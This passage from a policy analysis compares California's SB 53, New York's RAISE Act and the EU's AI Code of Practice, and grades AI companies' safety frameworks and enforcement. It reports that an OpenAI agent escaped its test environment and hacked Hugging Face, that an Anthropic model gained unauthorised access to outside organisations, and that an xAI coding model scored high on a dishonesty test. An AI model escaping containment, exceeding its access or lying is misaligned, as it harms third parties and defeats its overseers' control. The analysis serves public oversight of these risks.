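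SB 53 has no equivalent, so a California framework that was weak in 2026 can stay just as weak in 2030.

However, the duty is weaker for misuse safeguards, where it matters most. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for measuring danger, but these safeguards need only be "appropriate", and under the glossary best practice can count as appropriate. According to an introductory recital, appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art. If the AI Office gives that recital little weight, the companies' shared habits will set the standard for safeguards. A filter that every leading developer had dropped to save money would then no longer be best practice, so the competitive pressure Amodei described would lower the legal standard too.

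The duty also does little to settle how much risk is tolerable. A company could run the best available tests and still compare the results with a tier it had set too high. The AI Office could object that such a framework is not state of the art, but it would need some agreed view of where to set the tier, and companies still disagree about that.

Secrecy makes the state-of-the-art standard harder to apply. Developers send their Model Reports, the most informative documents, to the AI Office in confidence, so a developer may not know that a rival has a better test. Only the Office can compare all the reports and see who is behind. It also doesn't have to accept the industry's view of the state of the art, because the forefront of research includes work at universities and government institutes. This makes it harder for a few companies to keep the standard low, as long as officials have the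 expertise to contradict them.

The AI Office can make the vague terms more precise in several ways. It chairs a taskforce in which the signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently, which also gives the companies a say in its interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, turns the rules on who is responsible for risk inside a company into a detailed checklist, drawing on other safety-critical industries. Similar guidance on biological risk tiers would limit companies' discretion much more. The Code's drafters also wanted the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years.

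### What changed between the drafts and the final text

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the work at that stage mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. The final text continued this simplification by cutting the safety commitments from sixteen to ten.

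Much of the cut came from merging commitments. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment to assess whether the framework was adequate, and the final text makes this part of the rule on updating the framework. The final text keeps the third draft's main features, including risk tiers and state-of-the-art methods.

Two other changes seem to be more than editorial. The third draft had a separate commitment on independent outside assessment of risk. The final text moves the duty to bring in outsiders before release to an appendix and limits it to model testing. The third draft also had a commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture, so workers now rely mainly on the EU's general whistleblower law for protection. The drafters acknowledged that this law had gaps and asked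 the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel, which it has since opened.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026 the Commission's list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply, because it covers only models with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

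A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 by showing through other adequate means that it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Mätzler, drawing on experience as a legal representative of AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On that reading, the Code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it. A non-signer could still argue that Article 55 requires less than the Code does, and the EU's courts have not yet settled the point.

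The penalties are the same for signatories and non-signatories. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

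### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

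The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The Office may have little alternative, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's drafters had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

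Formal action nevertheless began within weeks. On 24 August the Office sent providers its first requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use of their models after release. Not every provider received them, because the Office was already in close contact with some. A company that ignores a formal request risks a second one and then a fine.

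The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

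The Code gives officials more information about what companies did than California's SB 53 does. Signatories promise to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly and might not cover such an attack.

The Commission may still lose the argument over jurisdiction. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's report say the AI Act exempts research and testing, and both incidents happened during tests. If they are right, the Office could struggle to penalise failures at the stage when a model has the fewest safeguards, even though the Code commits signatories to manage risk throughout development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reads the Act more broadly and warns companies that it may cover models they never release.

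Adequacy has played a smaller part so far. The topics Virkkunen named do not include where companies set their risk tiers. Uuk reports that in November, several civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including safety test results. The Commission already has the legal power to run such tests itself.

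*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December 2026. The Commission could open formal proceedings against both that month.

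## The case for each reading, and the facts on which they part

In California, New York, Illinois and the EU, the developer still decides how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. Some people who follow these laws closely think this is a sensible start, and others think it is a mistake that will be hard to undo. Most on both sides think competition tempts companies to cut corners on safety, and many want outsiders to check what companies do. They disagree about how companies and legislators will behave once such a law exists.

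### Who knows enough to write the rules

Supporters of these laws point to the companies' expertise. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that AI companies "know their own best practices better than regulators do". Ziosi and colleagues likewise argue that because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, SB 53 is right to trust them to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims.

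Biological weapons show why this is plausible. To set a useful capability threshold, somebody has to know how much a model can do once its refusals are removed, which tests predict success in a real laboratory, and how easily an attacker could fool the filters. Most of the people who learn these things work for the developers, so a state official would depend on what the developers had published.

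Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, has pressed this argument furthest. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the companies' frameworks "the best starting point we have" for official safety standards. The Trump administration had just cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and Ball reported that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 was reaching only a small set of American companies at the government's request. According to Ball, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Senior officials had fired the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of his arrival. Ball expected the government to refuse every request for approval until it had a standard, and he doubted that it could write a good one soon.

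Ball thus saw the realistic alternative to the companies' frameworks as an official who could refuse a release without stating what approval would have required. This is a good reply to anyone who compares the frameworks with an ideal regulator. But Ball had an interest in the matter. He had already agreed to join OpenAI that July, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The Next Web (2026) described him as a frequent critic of AI firms but said the move blurred the line between "writing the rules and benefiting from them".

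Critics mostly accept that the companies know more, but object to their conflict of interest. Brittney Gallagher makes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She grants that there was "a reasonable case for letting the AI companies lead" and that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards. But she argues that under the present laws, the party with the most to gain from a release both defines "safe enough" and judges whether the model meets that standard. In American accounting, by contrast, an expert board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, so no company writes the rules for its own audit.

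The strongest evidence for Gallagher's view comes from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original policy. That policy could have forced Anthropic to slow down after crossing a threshold while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the state laws let each company judge whether its own systems have those capabilities, and a company that cared less about safety would feel the same pressure.

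Some critics point to who helped write the laws. San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic gave technical assistance on SB 53 and that Senator Scott Wiener, its author, talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. That is weak evidence of self-dealing, because legislators routinely consult the industries they regulate. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about tests and safeguards and letting regulators update the rules.

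The overall pattern of state legislation is harder to dismiss. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". Companies can get that result without drafting any legislation, by opposing stronger bills.

The argument from expertise also justifies less than its supporters need it to. Suppose a developer's scientists estimate that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. Their training equips them to make that estimate, but not to decide whether the public should accept the extra risk. The state laws let companies both choose the tests and set the thresholds, but expertise is a good reason only for letting them choose the tests.

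### Whether firmer rules would age badly

Ball's other argument is about timing. In *Be It Enacted*, his 2025 proposal for a federal law, he wrote that prescriptive government rules for these risks are "likely to cause more problems than they solve". He would instead require large developers to assess and reduce the risks themselves and tell the public how they do it.

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he worried that "regulation invites path dependency". Governments seldom rewrite rules built around one picture of a technology. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to learn new skills while in use. Developers might achieve this by giving models very large working memories, in which case today's oversight would mostly still fit. But models might instead update their own weights during use. They would then change within weeks of a pre-release safety test, and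 a statute built around such tests would miss much of the danger.

SB 53's training-compute threshold, the same as SB 1047's, already illustrates the problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) pointed out that around the time SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the threshold. Part of its ability came from spending more computing time on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

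Training is also getting more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation, well below the threshold. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. Semafor wrote more generally in September 2026 that AI laws "become outdated almost immediately".

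Ball disliked the threshold in both bills, but he opposed SB 1047 for most of the time it was pending and supported SB 53, which wrote little besides the threshold into law.

These arguments count against detailed rules, but a law can be demanding without being detailed. The legal scholar Peter Salib made this point in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), a defense of New York's original RAISE bill. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Salib argued that standards have advantages in a field where nobody yet knows the best precautions. The original bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks. Companies would have chosen their own safeguards from thousands of possible measures, and a court could have decided whether they were good enough.

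Ball answers that courts can already do this. Under ordinary common law, a victim can sue a developer for carelessness, and Ball thinks this is enough for the next few years. But such lawsuits usually come after the harm. Ball himself has mocked the idea that victims of an engineered pandemic could take comfort in suing the terrorists, and suing the developer would not comfort them much more.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned in November 2025 against copying SB 53 into federal law, proposed instead that federal agencies turn the best of the companies' practices into minimum standards and revise them as the technology changed. It also wanted officials to have emergency powers, because under SB 53 a company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty to reduce it. These powers would answer much of Ball's worry about rigid rules if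 the agencies had competent staff, but his account of Washington in June 2026 is a reason to doubt that they would.

Ball's fear of getting stuck with a bad arrangement applies to light rules too, because a government can be just as slow to replace a light rule as an ambitious one. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that Congress might "lock in a standard that cannot keep up with an evolving technology". State legislatures can amend a law in most years, whereas Congress may take many years even when its members agree on the change. Ball's own federal proposal has this weakness. It would have barred new state laws on AI disclosure for three years but kept its own disclosure duties "in perpetuity".

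### What an enforceable promise is worth

Senator Scott Wiener took up the subject after people who worked at AI companies, and some founders, told him that the public was relying on non-binding pledges. After the veto of SB 1047, his office quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments from industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well". He has also said he was surprised that companies whose chief executives had promised safety testing to Congress and at Seoul fought a bill that would have written that promise into law.

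Bores uses an example to explain why such promises fail. Company A spends six months testing a model for safety. Company B spends three, launches first and takes customers from A. Next time, A also tests for three months, and after that both companies keep cutting their testing time.

Suppose SB 53 applies to both companies, and A's framework promises six months of testing while B's promises three. The attorney general can hold each company to its own figure, but B still launches first. A can match B by changing its framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The law makes that change public, but A has the same reason to make it as it would without the law.

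Bores's own bill addressed this by banning the release of unreasonably risky models, a ban New York later dropped. It would have applied to B no matter how little B's framework promised. New York also cut the maximum fines. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the original figures as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which fell to $1 million and $3 million.

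Bores's comparison with cybersecurity has the same gap. New York set security rules for financial firms in 2017 and for any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and the attorney general has since won settlements from firms that fell short. Bores notes that Wall Street did not move away. But those laws require reasonable security, and a firm can't meet that requirement just by following its own poor plan. The comparison supports the bill Bores sponsored better than the law New York enacted.

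Anthropic's claim for SB 53 is more modest and easier to defend. It said the law would let developers compete while disclosure stayed "mandatory, not optional". So a company can't gain an advantage by withholding information about its risks, and one that has promised six months of testing can't legally skip half of it for an urgent launch. That protection could matter, because a company may be most tempted to cut corners just before a launch.

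Wiener expects the risk of embarrassment to provide much of the remaining pressure on companies. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said the act was "not mandating what they have to do" but requiring them to be open about it. When his hosts asked whether a company could declare that it had no safety policy, he agreed that it could, but predicted that few or none would because of the "blowback".

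Americans for Responsible Innovation reads the law the same way but draws the opposite conclusion, objecting that a company could declare that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. Both may underestimate the attorney general's power to challenge a nearly empty document. Either way, embarrassment works best against a company with no policy, but few large developers would choose to have none. It works much less well against a long, polished framework whose threshold is too high, because only a specialist would notice.

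Gallagher cites Anthropic to support the critics' fear that companies will make enforceable promises vague. Anthropic had the strongest voluntary policy, yet for SB 53 it wrote a separate compliance document that she calls "vague and discretionary". If even the most safety-conscious company treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", she expects the rest of the industry to follow.

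Anthropic's request for more detailed disclosure partly addresses this problem, since a law that required specifics would leave less room for vague wording. It is also some evidence that the company saw the weakness before the law took effect. But it does not explain why Anthropic kept the details of its voluntary policy out of the document the law makes binding.

### What legislators would learn

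Some supporters do not expect SB 53 to make companies safer straight away. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies and one that waits may leave people exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma because companies' disclosures will show legislators what to require next. Ball adds that auditors working inside the companies would quickly learn which practices work, and might agree on common standards within a few years.

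But lawmakers can learn only from accurate information. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 by quoting the working group behind it. The working group had written that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. It thought independent checks were necessary, and SB 53 requires none.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher still, concluding that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That description fits the safety frameworks, which are plans. It is less accurate for the reports that companies publish with new models, which must summarise test results, and for the incident reports, which cover events that have already happened. A legislator would learn most from the incident reports.

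Critics also worry that a company obeying a weak law will seem safe. A developer can truthfully say that it complies with California's AI safety law, and a customer or senator may assume that an official has judged its safeguards, though none has. Analysts for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans.

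Some experts hold parts of both positions. Someone can think SB 53 was worth passing and still think it would be dangerous to stop there. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the bill's supporters. He complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops and urged Newsom to sign. In November 2026 he was among those asking EU leaders to verify what companies declare about their own models.

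### Paperwork, or a moat for the largest companies

Other critics think both sides exaggerate, because the duties will mostly produce documents. Reason Foundation likes SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment. But large developers must file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and Reason warns that these could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers unless officials analyse them and share what they learn. Brookings wonders whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

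While the bill was still pending, Out of Control's *More on SB 53* predicted "box‑checking governance, not better safety practices" and called for legal privilege to protect companies' summaries from plaintiffs. The concern is reasonable, because a safety researcher who expects a hostile lawyer to read a risk assessment will probably write it more cautiously, and the state will learn less. But privilege would also make it harder for victims to prove that a company knew about a danger.

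If these critics are right, the laws will not raise the floor, and companies will have little reason to fear the fines. Political lock-in could still happen, because a legislator might mistake many filings for safety. Reason Foundation thinks routine filings could instead push legislators "toward heavier tools". These predictions were made before anyone had seen how companies would comply.

Others suspect that the rules are meant to protect the leading companies. In June 2026 Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, called in the *New York Times* for Congress to require independent audits of AI developers. *The Federal AI Moat*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, accused Anthropic of selling "regulatory capture" through proposals like this. The argument, also made about other industries, is that a large company can easily afford lawyers and auditors, while a smaller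 rival may not be able to. IAPP quoted the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as saying that SB 53 itself would "chill" entrepreneurship.

The charge that SB 53 protects incumbents is weak, because its revenue test puts the heaviest duties on them. Salib made a similar argument about the original RAISE bill, which covered only developers spending at least $100 million on training. Few start-ups spend that much, and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan.

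The charge is stronger against the next step. Ball would like government-licensed private bodies, which supporters call independent verification organizations, to certify the largest AI companies. He is affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes the idea. Even if certification were voluntary, he expects that large corporations would avoid uncertified developers and that insurers might refuse to cover them. Ball sees this pressure as an advantage because companies would work hard to keep their certificates. A newcomer might see it as a barrier, especially if the certifiers had trained at the established companies.

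The complaint that these laws protect established developers from competition and the case that they raise the floor partly describe the same effect. Anthropic gains if rivals must pay for safeguards it already has. If those safeguards prevent attacks, the law has removed an unfair advantage from careless companies, but if they achieve little, it has only raised rivals' costs. Accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture therefore doesn't settle whether the rules improve safety.

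### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement turns on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

**Do weaker developers catch up?** If Bores and Anthropic are right, companies that lagged in 2025 should now be making firmer commitments, and their models should be harder to misuse in tests. If a company has only published a new document, that would support only the most modest claim for the laws. A company might also improve for other reasons, such as a scandal or a demanding customer, so the timing of any improvement matters.

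**Do strong developers promise less?** The best test for separating the law's effect from that of competition is to compare what the same company promises at the same time in its binding and voluntary documents. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance document "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy. Anthropic says much of the compliance document reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

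Both cases depend heavily on whether officials can enforce the promises. A promise they can't enforce does little to hold a company to its safety practices under competitive pressure, but it gives the company's lawyers little reason to weaken the wording. Critics who call SB 53 too weak to restrain companies, and also expect it to push them into vague promises, are therefore assuming a threat that worries the lawyers without restraining the executives. The two complaints are in tension, though both could be true because vague wording takes so little effort.

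The two readings differ on whether stricter laws will follow. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". If their theory is right, we should see legislators using what companies disclose to write stricter rules. If the critics are right, companies and cautious governors will treat the existing law as enough, or Congress will pass something similar and forbid the states to go further. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) saw that danger in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill. He judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state AI laws.

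## Whether weaker developers have moved towards the leaders

Weaker developers could catch up in what they promise or in how well their safeguards work. The promises are easier to check because the companies publish them.

### Who had a framework, and who has one now

Twelve companies had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, six others had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now better known as Z.ai. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the same six names in its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

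So the duty to have a framework changed little for the companies it covers. Brookings estimated that SB 53 applies to five to eight developers. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which were already among the twelve. xAI, a late adopter, published its first complete framework in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the bill.

The number of developers with safety frameworks had changed little by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five had frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published none.

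Four of the five had issued new or revised documents, though. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025 and revised it by March 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind issued new versions in April, and xAI issued one in December and another in June. Only OpenAI was still using its text from April 2025. Any effect of the law on these companies has to appear in these documents.

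### Where the frameworks stood in 2025

The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are the best available baseline. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and took their 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who inside the company is responsible.

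One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept for each danger, which for a biological weapon might be a number of deaths. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

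Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and no company passed 50% in any of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, so they do not treat these scores as exam marks. A more useful figure is their "peer ceiling", the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion. That is three times the median, so a law that only made every developer match its best peers on each criterion could, on paper, triple the typical score.

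Governance has the most room for improvement, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but have to invent much of the rest. A lawmaker who wanted quick gains could start with governance without settling any scientific question.

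A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39% on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none had a process for finding dangers not already listed. Weaker developers could not close these gaps by copying the leaders, because the leaders have not closed them either.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than as promises outsiders can hold it to. Their method has weaknesses. They score whether a commitment exists, so a company could do well with a biological threshold set far too high. They also scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the document the company had just written for SB 53, so Anthropic's leading score of 34% is for promises that California may not be able to enforce. SaferAI had also helped G42,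 which came third with 24%, to write its framework.

Rankings also depend on what the grader counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%, because it also counted things like safety research.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute asks seven outside experts to grade each company from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Besides frameworks, the index covers testing, harms from current products, governance, transparency, and plans for controlling much more powerful systems.

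Only Meta's overall grade rose between the winter 2025 edition and this one, from D to D+, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. The panel credited its new framework with giving more detail on how harm might come about. xAI fell from D to F and from fourth place to seventh. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai also received lower grades, while the grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not change.

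| Developer | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Current harms grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Alibaba | no framework | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F | D- |
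| Mistral | no framework | F | F |

Only one of the weaker companies improved, which is little evidence that they are catching up. But the comparison over time is rough. This edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of any company's change may come from these additions. The panel also graded xAI on its August 2025 framework, although xAI had replaced it in December.

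xAI has published a safety framework, but its grade was only one notch above the D- given to Alibaba and Z.ai, which have published none. Those two companies got a D- partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams.

The gap can also narrow without any improvement by weaker developers if the leaders keep retreating from their commitments. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding rather than the rankings.

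### Biological weapons in two legal frameworks

Letter grades don't show what the companies committed to, so the table compares the biological commitments in Anthropic's compliance framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, with those in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). xAI dated its document 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complies with the act.

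| | Anthropic's compliance framework | xAI's framework, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Two tiers of ability: helping to make known weapons, and helping to make novel ones | None for ability. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| Safeguards | Automated detection, monitoring after release, rewards for people who report flaws | Refusal training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on listed topics such as acquiring dangerous pathogens |
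| If safeguards fall short | The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | The limit is a condition of release, but xAI may decide that a release's benefits outweigh the risk a test shows |
| Who decides | The company | The company |

Suppose Anthropic and xAI each trained a model that outperforms expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. Anthropic would have to place the model in one of its tiers and make a corresponding safety argument. Gallagher thinks this means little because, in her reading, the tiers carry no binding mitigations, but the score would at least trigger a process. xAI runs a similar virology test but set no threshold for it, so the score would trigger no definite process, and xAI could release the model as long as its filters worked.

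If the filters worked badly and each model answered one restricted question in ten, xAI would have missed its own numerical target, and an official could show that from the test results. Anthropic's document, as summarised, has no such target, so an official would have to argue about whether the company's judgement was reasonable. On this point, xAI's promise is easier to enforce, even though it is the weaker developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes xAI and Magic as unusual for relying so heavily on benchmark figures.

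An answer rate of 1 in 20 is not reassuring. If failures were random, someone who asked twenty different restricted questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also did not specify how hard its testers must try to get past the filters. It lets vetted customers bypass the filters and exempts information that is easy to find online.

Both documents could satisfy SB 53, because each describes the company's approach to thresholds, safeguards, review before release and internal governance. The attorney general might object that xAI's number measures refusals, whereas the act refers to thresholds for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. xAI could answer, probably successfully, that it described the capability tests it uses and that the act does not require it to set a pass mark.

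The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that xAI's earlier framework named no one with authority over releases. The December version assigns "risk owners" to watch for problems but still does not name who decides on a release. Anthropic's voluntary policy is better on this point because it gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also requires approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major part. However, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to write this policy.

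### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. xAI (2025) met the date with a draft that had "X%" where the thresholds belonged. Beside one X it suggested 15% as an example, on a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.1%. In July the company released Grok 4 without the usual report on its safety tests. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's scores on hacking tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

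The complete version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed on 20 August, six months late. xAI had replaced the draft's capability thresholds with two limits on behaviour, the 1-in-20 rule for biology and chemistry and a limit on lying. The limit on lying uses a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutrally worded question with its answer to the same question under pressure to lie. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time.

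A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%.

xAI explained that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the result was no serious concern. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the limit had no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger worry when it works as an agent, running code by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

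Both scores are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. The same critic argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger the limit was supposed to address, so a model could pass and still be dangerous, or fail and be fairly harmless. The critic also noticed that xAI had not disclosed whether the coding model met the biology limit, which matters more. The episode does show how a company behaved when its own rule got in the way of a product and nobody could fine it, since SB 53 was still a bill.

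In December xAI kept both limits in the framework it wrote for SB 53, and from 1 January the attorney general could in principle have fined the company for another release like the one in August. For six months California's law made a weaker developer's loose promise enforceable, as its supporters had said it would.

xAI (2026) then replaced the document with a new version, effective 30 June, and both limits disappeared.

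The June framework is better than the December version in several respects. It covers all four dangers that the EU Code requires developers to address, including harmful manipulation, which the December version left out. It commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also treats AI-assisted hacking as a core danger, whereas the December version relied on ordinary refusals to prevent cyberattacks because xAI considered its models worse than human professionals at hacking. The security plans now take account of state-backed thieves as well as criminals, and xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

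But almost nothing in it can be checked. It no longer names tests or lists the steps towards a biological weapon that xAI's models must not help with. The company promises to review "risk tiers" without saying what the tiers are.

Some of the wording is close to that of Anthropic's compliance framework. Both companies say they weigh the "scale and probability of harm" and review tiers for each category of risk that include "appropriate safety margins", though the laggard copied the sentence about tiers without including the tiers themselves. So it seems to have moved towards a leader, but towards the leader's legal document rather than its more demanding voluntary policy.

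This kind of convergence takes little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template that METR assembled mainly from the EU Code and SB 53. It has a section for almost all of the two texts' requirements. METR warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The template does define its tiers, one of which covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But a company could adopt the headings, leave out the definitions, and still have a document that looks thorough.

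### What the safeguards do in practice

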